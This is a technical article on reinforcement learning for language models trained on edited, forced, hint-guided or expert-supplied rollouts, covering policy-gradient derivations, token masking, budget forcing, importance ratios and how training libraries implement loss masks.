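# Training on edited, forced or hint-guided rollouts in language-model reinforcement learning

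## What are edited, forced and hint-guided rollouts, and why train on them?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer to a problem, a program checks the answer, and a learning rule makes the words of successful answers more likely and the words of failed answers less likely. In the plain version, the model writes every word it learns from. In a growing number of other methods, the people who run the training supply the opening of a solution, add a hint to the problem, swap a word in the middle of the reasoning, cut the reasoning off at a limit, or place an expert's finished solution among the model's own attempts. The learning rule then receives text that is partly someone else's work, although in its basic form it assumes that the model produced all of it.

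### The learning rule

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The model is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects actions, because it turns a context into probabilities for the next token. A rollout is one complete text generated for a prompt during training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop in which the current policy generates rollouts for a batch of problems, a reward function scores them, and an update changes the policy, which then generates the next batch of rollouts.

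For mathematics, the reward often comes from a simple checker. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a pattern-matching program extracts it. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, a lucky guess scores 1 and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line scores 0.

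The update has to turn that single number into a change for each of perhaps thousands of tokens. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the policy-gradient rule:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is all the text before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. For each token, the formula takes the change to the parameters that would make the token more likely in that place, multiplies it by the advantage $\hat A_t$, and averages the results over all tokens. The advantage measures how much better the reward was than a baseline. A token becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

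Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same problem. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the rollout gets this value. Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successes, including pointless digressions, and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, including good steps. Some later versions, including Yan and colleagues', skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their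 signs.

Generating text is expensive, so trainers often take several update steps from one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. The importance ratio corrects for this. It divides the token's probability under the policy in training by its probability under the process that produced it, written $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

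If a token had probability 0.10 when the old policy sampled it and has probability 0.11 under the current policy, its ratio is 1.1. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the learning is on-policy. Learning is off-policy when the text came from another source, such as an earlier version of the same model or a human writer. In practice, many researchers still say "on-policy" when the old policy is a few steps behind.

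Large ratios can wreck a model, so Schulman and colleagues clip them. For each token their objective takes

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. A token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage earns none once its ratio falls below 0.8. Because the formula takes the smaller of two values, clipping never hides a change in the wrong direction: if a good token's ratio has dropped to 0.5, the update still pulls it back up. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds a useful caution, that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio and does not bound the ratio itself. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues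 measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all. Those are robots rather than language models, but GRPO inherited the device.

### Eight attempts that all fail

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is zero, and so are the mean, each reward minus the mean, and the standard deviation. The formula would then give 0/0, but in practice a small constant in the denominator makes the result 0, as in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Every token of all eight rollouts therefore has a weight of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

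*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a real group of this kind, on a problem where the model could run code. Four attempts hit the limit of 8,192 tokens without ever calling the code interpreter. A fifth hit it after a single failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a badly designed algorithm. These failures need different corrections, but GRPO gives all eight attempts an advantage of zero, so raising the learning rate does not help.

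The original GRPO objective also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model. By the formula, this penalty can still move the policy when every advantage is zero, but it pulls the policy back towards the reference and carries no information about the problem. Yan and colleagues leave the penalty out.

How often this happens depends on $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a group of $K$ fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^K$. For groups of sixteen, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives this as 18.5% at $p=0.1$ and 2.8% at $p=0.2$. For groups of eight, the same formula gives 43% at $p=0.1$ and 92% at $p=0.01$. So the signal disappears most often on the problems where the model has most to learn. (A group whose attempts all succeed also yields only zeros, but the policy can already solve that problem.) Larger groups help only up to a point.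 *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem "hard" only if 512 attempts yield roughly no success.

These groups take as long to generate as any others. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation takes from about 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step, and they measured 49% on a workload with shorter answers. It is harder to establish from data whether all-fail groups also hold a model back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across checkpoints, between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. But a weaker checkpoint fails more problems anyway, so the correlation would appear even if all-fail groups did no harm, which makes it weaker evidence than the algebra.

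A trainer can discard all-fail groups, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. This avoids some useless computation, but as Beliaev (2026) points out in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, filtering cannot produce a correct rollout where the model has none. Helping the model can produce one. Xia and colleagues give the chance that a group of $G$ attempts with success rate $p$ contains both successes and failures as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, which peaks at $p=1/2$. With eight attempts, help that lifts the success rate from 1% to 50% raises that chance from about 8% to over 99%. This is the main reason for putting foreign text into training, but having a signal doesn't guarantee that the model learns something it can still use without the help.

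### Where the edits enter

The kinds of help and other edits that trainers make differ first in where they enter the text. Most of the examples below use the equation $x^2-5x+6=0$.

| Edit | Where it enters | Example text | Effect on the model's own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | The prompt | "Try factoring the left-hand side." | None: the model samples its whole answer |
| Prefix | The start of the answer | "We need two numbers with sum 5 and product 6. They are" | Insertion |
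| Added words midway | A chosen point in the reasoning | "Let me check that step." | Insertion |
| Forced continuation | The point where the model would stop thinking | "Wait" | Replacement of the stop |
| Forced end of thinking | A token limit | "Final Answer:" | Insertion |
| Expert solution | The group of attempts | "The left side is (x − 2)(x − 3), so x = 2 or x = 3." | None: all tokens of this rollout come from outside |

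In a hint-guided rollout, the policy reads a hint but still samples every token of the answer, so the rollout is not strictly an edited one. Hints vary widely in how much of the solution they reveal. The factoring hint in the table comes from Xia and colleagues, who contrast it with a hint that states the factorization, so the model no longer has to work out the critical step itself.

With a prefix, the policy must continue from text it did not generate. Beliaev puts the first part of a reference solution in the model's own turn, where such text is also called a prefill, and varies its length to control difficulty, since the model finishes correctly more often when it receives more of the solution. But on five problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key idea, and then jumped. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of how to suppress reasoning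 rather than of training, uses a much shorter prefill, consisting of the words "The answer is" and an opened answer box. *POPE* (2026) uses a hint like a prefix, putting a partial solution in the prompt and instructing the model to continue from where it ends.

The forced edits act on thinking, the reasoning that many current models write before their answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced them together as budget forcing. In its example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. The program suppresses the token that would end the thinking and appends "Wait". The model then rereads the question, recounts and gets 3. To end thinking early, the program appends the end-of-thinking token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:".

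Insertion keeps every choice the policy made in the text, but replacement removes one, here the choice to stop. The policy-gradient average then has no term for that choice unless the trainer stores it separately. How training changes the probability of stopping then depends on how the loss treats the "Wait" that replaced it.

Adding an expert solution to the group leaves the model's own attempts unchanged. Yan and colleagues combine seven attempts by the model with one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. They keep only expert solutions that a checker has verified, so a group in which all seven attempts fail still contains one reward of 1, and the advantages are no longer zero.

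### Other motives, and edits that remain in use

Some of these edits are meant to control length rather than rescue failed groups. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small thinking models from the open Qwen3 family that never closed their reasoning on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, so the evaluators had the serving software end it after 32,000 tokens. Other edits save computation. Setlur and colleagues cut their prefixes from correct solutions that had already been sampled, and a rollout that starts halfway through a solution needs less new text. Beliaev completed about 2.1 passes over the training problems with the compute that ordinary GRPO used for one, counting the compute for reading the prefixes but not for a one-time calibration.

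A trainer can also teach a policy to recover from errors by starting it from flawed reasoning and rewarding a correct finish. Setlur and colleagues tried something similar in controlled experiments, where they put a poor strategy into the prefix. Training taught the policy to abandon that strategy with less computation than standard reinforcement learning needed. They hypothesize that more frequent rewards let the policy find the flaw sooner.

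Whether an edit remains when people use the model matters more than any of these motives. Hints disappear after training, and Beliaev shortens his prefixes to nothing before training ends. Other edits are made only when the model is in use. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model by plain imitation of 1,000 worked examples and forced its thinking only at test time. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) likewise describes a stop sentence, beginning "Considering the limited time by the user", that operators insert at a limit they choose. According to the report, the ability to answer from half-finished thinking was "not explicitly trained".

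Some edits are used both during and after training. Qwen3's training examples for answering without reasoning contain an empty thinking block, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) shows the same block as a prefill in everyday use. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the "Wait" that forces a model to continue with a special token, and trains that token's embedding with reinforcement learning.

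A policy therefore has two scores, which can differ. Its edited return is the expected reward with the edits in place, and its unedited return is the expected reward without them. The edited return is what matters for a model that will always run under a thinking limit. If a model trained on hints will be used without them, only the unedited return matters, and a policy that does well only when the hint is present has come to rely on it.

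This raises two separate questions. The first is how the loss should count a token that the policy did not choose. A trainer can mask the token, which leaves it out of the loss, or weight it by an importance ratio, though a sentence that a person typed has no obvious probability to use as the denominator. The second is whether the policy adapts to the edits by anticipating them, relying on them or resisting them. Deciding how to count the tokens does not settle this second question. For example, a masked token contributes no term of its own to the update, but it stays in the context $s_t$ of every later token, so the policy still learns what to write after it.

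## How should the loss treat tokens the policy did not choose?

The policy-gradient rule comes from differentiating expected reward. In an edited rollout, an editor, which may be a person, a program or another model, inserts some of the tokens. Repeating the derivation with the editor included shows how much weight the loss should give each inserted token.

### Insertions

Take a rollout $\tau$ in which the policy sampled some tokens, the editor added others, and nobody removed anything. Let $M$ be the positions the policy filled and $E$ the positions the editor filled. The probability of the whole text is a product of policy factors and editor factors:

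$$P_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{t\in M}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\prod_{k\in E}e(u_k\mid s_k)$$

Here $e(u_k\mid s_k)$ is the probability that the editor intervenes after the text $s_k$ and adds token $u_k$. Each decision not to intervene contributes a similar factor. If the editor is a program that always inserts the same sentence in the same place, all these factors are 1.

The edited return is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible rollouts, where $R$ is the reward. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the edited return is the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the editor's terms drop out because they don't contain $\theta$:

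$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{edited}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t\in M}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

For insertions, the ordinary policy gradient with the inserted tokens masked is the exact gradient of the edited return. If the prefix for the quadratic equation ends in "They are" and the policy writes "2 and 3", only the tokens of "2 and 3" have a term in the loss, and each term uses the probability the policy gave that token with the prefix in its context. GRPO still makes its usual approximations, such as clipping and dividing by the standard deviation, as it does without edits.

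Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves this gradient unchanged. At any position, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own choices is the derivative of the sum of all its probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is zero, and multiplying by a constant baseline keeps it zero.

The mask removes the editor's tokens from the loss, but tokens before an insertion still receive credit for everything after it. Suppose a program adds "Let me check that step" after each arithmetic slip, and the check leads to a correct answer. The reward is 1, so the policy's own slip tokens get a positive advantage. This is correct for the edited return, because a slip lowers the expected reward only slightly while the program is running. But a trainer who wants the policy to avoid slips when the program is not running is maximizing the wrong quantity, however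 the inserted sentence is masked.

The derivation assumes that the editor does not depend on the policy's weights. A program that intervenes wherever the policy spreads its probability over many tokens violates this assumption, because changing the weights changes where it intervenes. Beliaev's program is a milder case. It lengthens or shortens the prefixes according to the policy's recent success rate, so the editor does depend on the weights over a whole run. Within a single update, however, each prefix is fixed, and masking gives the exact gradient for that text. The gradient omits only the later effect that a better policy will get shorter prefixes.

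Without a mask, the loss includes a term for each inserted token, as if the policy had chosen it. The harm depends on the kind of edit. If all rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prefix, the terms for each prefix token are weighted by the group's advantages, which sum to zero, so they cancel as long as every rollout's tokens carry equal weight and clipping doesn't interfere. They no longer cancel if each rollout's loss is divided by that rollout's length. With one success of 500 tokens (advantage +1) and one failure of 1,000 tokens (advantage −1), each prefix token gets a net weight of 1/500 − 1/1000 = +1/1000, and the policy learns to imitate the prefix only because the success was shorter. Text inserted midway usually differs between rollouts or follows different context, so its terms don't cancel even with equal weights.

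### Replacements

When budget forcing replaces a stop with "Wait", the text no longer shows what the policy chose. Let $a_t$ be the token the policy sampled and $u_t$ the token that ends up in the text, with $u_t=a_t$ wherever the editor leaves the token alone. The editor's factor now depends on what the policy tried to do:

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;e(u_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The same steps give the same kind of sum, but it runs over every token the policy sampled, including the ones the editor removed. The exact gradient therefore has a term for the removed stop, multiplied by the reward that came after "Wait". The term belongs there because the policy's decision to stop triggered the "Wait", and all later text followed from it, even though the stop never took effect. Masking the position drops this term.

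A small example shows how much that matters. At the point where it might end its thinking, a policy stops with probability 0.80, goes on reasoning with probability 0.19 and writes "Wait" of its own accord with probability 0.01. It succeeds half the time after a stop, 70% of the time after going on and 60% of the time after "Wait". A program replaces every stop with "Wait", and the continuation succeeds equally often whoever wrote the word. The edited return is

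$$0.80\times0.6+0.19\times0.7+0.01\times0.6=0.619$$

and this serves as the baseline. The quantity to follow is the gradient on the stop logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability of stopping. When the policy samples a stop, raising this logit by a small amount raises the log-probability of the sampled token at a rate of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. When it samples anything else, the rate is −0.80. Each outcome contributes its probability, times its reward minus the baseline, times this rate:

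$$0.80(-0.019)(0.20)+0.19(0.081)(-0.80)+0.01(-0.019)(-0.80)=-0.0152$$

The exact gradient makes stopping slightly less likely, because the success rate after an attempt to stop is 0.6, slightly below the average, compared with 0.7 after continuing.

Masking the replaced position removes the first of the three products, and the other two sum to −0.0122. If the loss instead treats "Wait" as the policy's own token, the first product keeps the same probability and reward, but its rate is wrongly −0.80 instead of 0.20, so it becomes +0.0122. The total is then exactly zero, and the policy learns nothing about stopping, even though it sampled a stop four times out of five.

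Without edits, the return is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.539, and with that as the baseline the gradient on the stop logit is 0.80 × (0.5 − 0.539) = −0.0312. The push away from stopping is twice as strong because a real stop succeeds only half the time. The same calculation for the other two logits completes the comparison:

| Treatment of the replaced stop | Stop | Go on | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
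| Credit the removed stop (exact for the edited return) | −0.0152 | +0.0154 | −0.0002 |
| Mask the position | −0.0122 | +0.0125 | −0.0003 |
| Credit "Wait" as the policy's own | 0 | +0.0154 | −0.0154 |
| For comparison: exact gradient of the unedited return | −0.0312 | +0.0306 | +0.0006 |

Including "Wait" in the loss shifts the penalty from one token to another. "Wait" now appears in 81% of the rollouts, and those rollouts succeed slightly less often than average. The loss therefore lowers the probability of a word the policy hardly ever used, and it does so about 81 times as strongly as the exact gradient would.

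In this example, masking gives the gradient on the stop logit the right sign and 80% of the right size. When the baseline is the mean edited return and the program replaces every stop, the masked gradient equals the exact gradient times the probability of stopping, which is 80% here. If the policy stopped only 10% of the time, the masked gradient would be 10% of the right size.

Masking a replaced choice also makes the result depend on the baseline. A constant baseline adds no bias when the average includes all of the policy's choices, but here the most common one is missing. The masked gradient on the stop logit is −0.111 with no baseline and +0.009 with a baseline of 0.75, so the update with the baseline would make stopping more likely. The exact gradient is −0.0152 in both cases. Two trainers who mask the same data but estimate the baseline differently could therefore push the policy in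 opposite directions.

A trainer who stored only the final text but knows the editing rule can still recover the exact gradient. "Wait" appears in the text whenever the policy samples either "stop" or "Wait", so its probability there is the sum of their probabilities, 0.81. Differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives −0.0152 again.

A program can also prolong thinking by banning the stop token, so that the sampler draws only from the remaining tokens and nothing gets replaced. Going on would then have probability 0.19/0.20 = 0.95. The stop logit would not affect the text, so its exact gradient would be zero. Two programs that both "force the model to continue" can therefore need different losses.

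The discussion so far covers how to compute the gradient of the edited return correctly, not whether the edited return is the right goal. Suppose "Wait" led to success 90% of the time. The edited return would be 0.862, and its exact gradient on the stop logit would be 0.80 × (0.9 − 0.862) = +0.0304. Training on this gradient would make the policy try to stop more often, because each attempt triggers a useful "Wait". The gradient of the unedited return would be −0.0336, so the policy would learn a habit that hurts it once the program is removed.

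### How an inserted token gets credit by accident

Training software can credit a forced "Wait" to the policy by default, though few trainers would choose to do so. Some programs recompute the importance ratio's denominator, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, instead of taking it from the sampler's records. Before the first update, they run the finished text through the policy once and record each token's probability. For the forced "Wait", this pass gives 0.01. The first update then divides 0.01 by 0.01 and gets a ratio of 1, the same as for any token the policy sampled.

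But the process that produced the text writes "Wait" with probability 0.81, so the correct ratio is 0.01/0.81, or about 0.012. Clipping does not correct the mistake, because a ratio of 1 is in the middle of the permitted range. It only limits how far the policy can move in one batch. Once the policy's probability of "Wait" has risen from 0.010 to 0.012, the ratio reaches 1.2 and a positive advantage adds no further gradient. In the next batch, the program computes a new "old" probability and the ratio starts again at 1.

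The proper denominator is easy to find when the foreign text came from a known model. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, store successful rollouts from earlier in training and mix them into later groups. For a replayed token, they divide by its probability under the past policy that wrote it, not under the current one. They say three earlier replay methods omitted this correction. They also call the resulting gradient estimate unbiased, which overstates the result because a single-token ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the probability of reaching its context. The full correction multiplies the ratios across the whole rollout, and this product can quickly become very large. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a weight of about 21,000. To keep the policy exploring, Zhan and colleagues deliberately depart further from the exact correction on replayed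 text by dropping the clipping and replacing the ratio $w$ with $w/(w+\beta)$.

### Reweighting towards the unedited return

Importance ratios suggest a way to have it both ways: generate text with the edits, then reweight it so that the average matches what the policy would have done alone. In the example, rollouts that go on keep a weight of 1, since the program leaves them alone, and rollouts with "Wait" get a weight of 0.012, because the policy alone would rarely have written it. The reweighted average reward is

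$$0.19\times0.7+0.81\times\frac{0.01}{0.81}\times0.6=0.139$$

The true unedited return is 0.539. The missing 0.400 is the 80% of rollouts that would have stopped, times their success rate of 0.5. The program prevented every one of those stops, so the data don't show that a real stop succeeds half the time, and reweighting cannot recover an outcome that never occurs in the data. With the unedited return as the baseline, the reweighted gradient on the stop logit is −0.0250 instead of −0.0312. The reweighted gradient is also missing a term, so it changes with the baseline, as the masked gradient does.

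Reweighting works only if every token the policy might choose has some chance of surviving the edit. If the program left one stop in ten unedited, stops would make up 8% of the tokens at that point. Each would get a weight of 0.80/0.08 = 10, and the average would come out at 0.539, as it should. The estimate would be noisy, though, because a few rollouts with a weight of 10 would dominate it.

Importance weighting usually doesn't work for a prefix. A program that always inserts the same opening produces it with probability 1, so the weight is defined and equals the policy's own probability of writing that opening. If the prefix has 100 tokens and the policy would have given each a probability of 0.5, the weight is about $8\times10^{-31}$. The data also contain no rollouts with any other opening. Practical methods skip this correction for prefixes, train on the edited return, and rely on what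 the policy learns carrying over to problems without a prefix.

When a rollout is an expert solution, the policy chose none of its tokens, so Yan and colleagues had to choose a denominator for every token's importance ratio. If a trainer removes a hint before the update, the ratio is between token probabilities computed in two different contexts. A forced prefix is the simplest case, because masking its tokens out of the loss handles it exactly.

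### Masks in published methods

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, write the mask into their objective. Their method, RECAP, places flawed reasoning at the start of the model's thinking and rewards the model for overriding it. When a prompt has such a prefix, the loss and the importance ratios cover only the tokens after it. The length divisor also counts only those tokens, so a 1,000-token rollout with a 300-token prefix adds 700 to it.

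The divisor affects the size of the update, though not its direction within one rollout. If Peng and colleagues had divided by the full length, each of the policy's own tokens in a group of such rollouts would have counted 30% less than in a group without prefixes. The gap can be far larger with search results. Dividing by the full length would give a rollout with 200 of the model's own tokens and 800 retrieved tokens a fifth of its proper weight.

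*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how much masking helps. It trains models to look things up while reasoning. The model writes a query between two markers, and a program finds three passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts them into the text. The model then continues, and can search again, until it answers or has used up its four actions. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The program is an editor that doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the derivation applies and masking is the exact treatment. Jin and colleagues mask the passages in both the policy loss and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Masking them in the penalty makes sense because it compares the probabilities the two models assign to text the policy sampled.

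They trained two base models with and without the mask, using PPO (Schulman et al.), which learns its baseline with a second network. They tested the models on seven sets of questions. The figures are the share of answers that were exact matches.

| Question set | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 3B, masked | 3B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
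| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| Musique | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

Masking raised the average score by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 16% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues call the advantage consistent, which is true of the larger model. The smaller model scored slightly higher without the mask on Musique and Bamboogle, but it failed almost all questions in both sets, and the gap on Bamboogle is only two answers out of 125.

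The size of the effect should be read with caution, because the tables give one figure per condition, with no spread across repeated runs. Training was also unstable, and when a run diverged, Jin and colleagues went back to the last stable checkpoint. Switching the larger base model from PPO to GRPO, with the mask in place, lowered its average from 0.431 to 0.350, nearly as much as removing the mask did. The learning algorithm and its stability therefore matter about as much here as the treatment of inserted text. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with the mathematics and has a plausible cause. Retrieved text could run to 500 tokens, the same as the limit for a response, so without the mask a large part of the update would have trained the model to predict Wikipedia passages that appeared in successful rollouts.

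That explanation also suggests the result doesn't apply to every kind of edit. Search results differ from rollout to rollout, so there is no reason to expect their unmasked terms to cancel. If all rollouts in a group share a prefix, the algebra implies that leaving it unmasked should do much less harm. Jin and colleagues did not test that case.

Jin and colleagues define the mask as 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for retrieved tokens, which leaves out one of their own insertions. If the model produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the text and lets the model continue. This insertion reads like the model's own thinking because it's in the first person, but the policy didn't sample it, so by the derivation it should be masked out of the loss.

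The rule depends on whether the policy sampled a token, not on the token's content. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, but it has the model write down the relevant facts as "evidence" and keeps that evidence in the loss. The evidence may repeat a document almost word for word, but the policy sampled it, and training is partly meant to teach the policy which facts to copy.

### Masks in training software

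In widely used software, the mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per token. *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, describes an output with three lists: the prompt's token IDs, the response's token IDs, and a response mask with 1 for each token the model generated and 0 for each token from a tool. Hugging Face's library TRL works similarly. According to *From Responses To Trajectories*, a set of slides on TRL, it multiplies a mask for the completion by a mask for tool output, so a token counts toward the loss only if both are 1.

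This format works well for insertions, but it has no place for a removed token. Each position holds one token, which is both the context for later tokens and the choice that the loss scores. Search programs only add text, so one token per position is enough for them. Forced thinking replaces a stop token with "Wait", so it needs "Wait" as context and the stop token for the loss. A trainer who uses the standard lists can mask the position or score "Wait" as if the policy had chosen it, but scoring the stop token requires extra code.

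Libraries provide masks for tool output, but other edits usually need custom code. TRL accepts a generation function that the user writes, and Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* requires this function to return the prompt's tokens, the completion's tokens and their log-probabilities, but not a mask. If the function splices "Wait" into the completion and returns only those three lists, the trainer cannot distinguish that word from the policy's own. The function must also supply a log-probability for a token that the policy did not sample. A mask makes that number irrelevant, but without one it can end up in the denominator of the ratio. *Multi-turn Training*, the manual for another library, swift, lets each turn return its own loss mask but does not require it.

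Masked text can still count toward the limit on completion length. In TRL, this limit covers the model's text and tool results together, as Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains, so long insertions can end an episode before the model has answered.

The same guide describes a filter that leaves out some of the policy's own tokens. When training a coding agent with TRL, the user can restrict the loss to turns in which the agent called a tool, which skips closing remarks such as "done". By the derivation, the skipped turns belong in the loss because the policy sampled them. Leaving them out resembles masking the replaced stop. If the agent gives up with a plain sentence when it should have run another test, the loss does not directly penalize the choice to give up.

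### When the tokens themselves change

A loss mask has to line up with the tokens, and edited text often loses that alignment on the way to the trainer. The model produces token IDs. A program decodes them into text, looks for a tool call, adds the result, reformats the conversation and tokenizes it all again. The same string can correspond to several token sequences, so retokenizing may not return the tokens the model sampled. nano-verl's *Agentic RL Training* gives the marker that opens a model's thinking as an example. The parser can also change the text. In an example from *Agent Loop*, a Chinese edition of verl's documentation, the parser removes a tool call from the middle of a sentence and stores it separately, which leaves a sentence the model never wrote.

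Even a one-token difference misaligns the mask. Say the model wrote 40 tokens, a tool added 50, and the model wrote 30 more. If the second conversion turns the first 40 tokens into 39, the old mask counts the first token of the tool's text as the policy's own and drops the first token of the model's next turn. The mask also has 120 entries for 119 tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) lists the symptoms as occasional spikes in the loss and, eventually, an error about mismatched shapes. The error at least stops the run. If the lengths happen to agree, the trainer keeps computing ratios for tokens the policy didn't choose.

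verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* documents a fault of this silent kind. If the program that joins the turns doesn't match the model's chat format, it may leave out, say, the line break after each turn, and the model then trains on boundaries it will never meet in use. Nothing fails while this happens. verl therefore replays a few fixed conversations before the first rollout, compares the boundaries with the correct format, and by default refuses to start if they differ.

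The remedy is to keep the original token numbers throughout. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that makes the server return them along with the text, and TRL's coding-agent mode records them for each turn and builds its training data from them. Inserting a sentence then means tokenizing it once and appending its tokens to the list and the same number of zeros to the mask. Beliaev takes a related precaution by cutting prefixes only at the ends of sentences. A cut in the middle of a word could force the policy to continue from a fragment that it would normally have written within a single token.

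Some chat formats also delete text. The Qwen3 format drops reasoning from before the latest user message. If the model generated a turn without that reasoning in context, the loss must also score the turn without it, because $s_t$ in the derivation is the text the policy was conditioned on. By default, verl keeps all reasoning in context during both generation and training. The ratios are then computed with the right context, but the model is trained with earlier reasoning that the chat format removes in ordinary use. verl's developers were still evaluating the effects in May 2026.

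## What happens when a complete expert solution joins the model's own attempts?

In Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, each group contains one solution by DeepSeek-R1 and seven attempts by the policy. The policy writes its attempts from the ordinary prompt, without seeing R1's solution. GRPO then computes the advantages over all eight, which Yan and colleagues call mixed-policy GRPO. They started with 94,000 mathematics problems, discarded the R1 solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, and kept about 45,000.

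If only the expert succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8. LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the expert's solution gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and each of the policy's attempts gets −0.125. If three of the policy's attempts also succeed, the mean rises to 0.5 and all four correct solutions get +0.5. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The expert's influence on each problem therefore decreases as the policy learns to solve it, without a manually set schedule.

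If the policy never solves a problem, the −0.125 on its failures adds nothing to the gradient on average. All its attempts carry the same constant, and a constant times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, which is also why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Each update still makes the sampled failures less likely, but these changes cancel over many groups, so whatever the policy learns from such a problem comes from the expert's text.

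The policy can come to rely on a hint or a prefix because it is in the context while the policy writes. R1's solution is never in the context, and the policy's own attempts can still be used to estimate its return on unedited rollouts. The difficulty is deciding how to weight R1's tokens in the loss.

### An importance ratio with a denominator of 1

A true importance ratio would divide each token's probability under the policy by its probability under R1. Yan and colleagues replace R1's probability with 1, so the "ratio" is the policy's probability of the token. They do this because R1 splits text into tokens differently from the policy, and because a constant lets them use published solutions without running R1 over them again.

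A denominator of 1 assumes that R1 would always write this solution, but R1 sampled it and could have written another. Suppose that at some point R1 writes "so" or "hence" with probability 0.5 each, while the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The true ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1 over R1's choices, as importance ratios should. With a denominator of 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Each weight equals the true ratio times R1's probability, so it falls furthest below the true ratio where R1 had several likely ways to continue.

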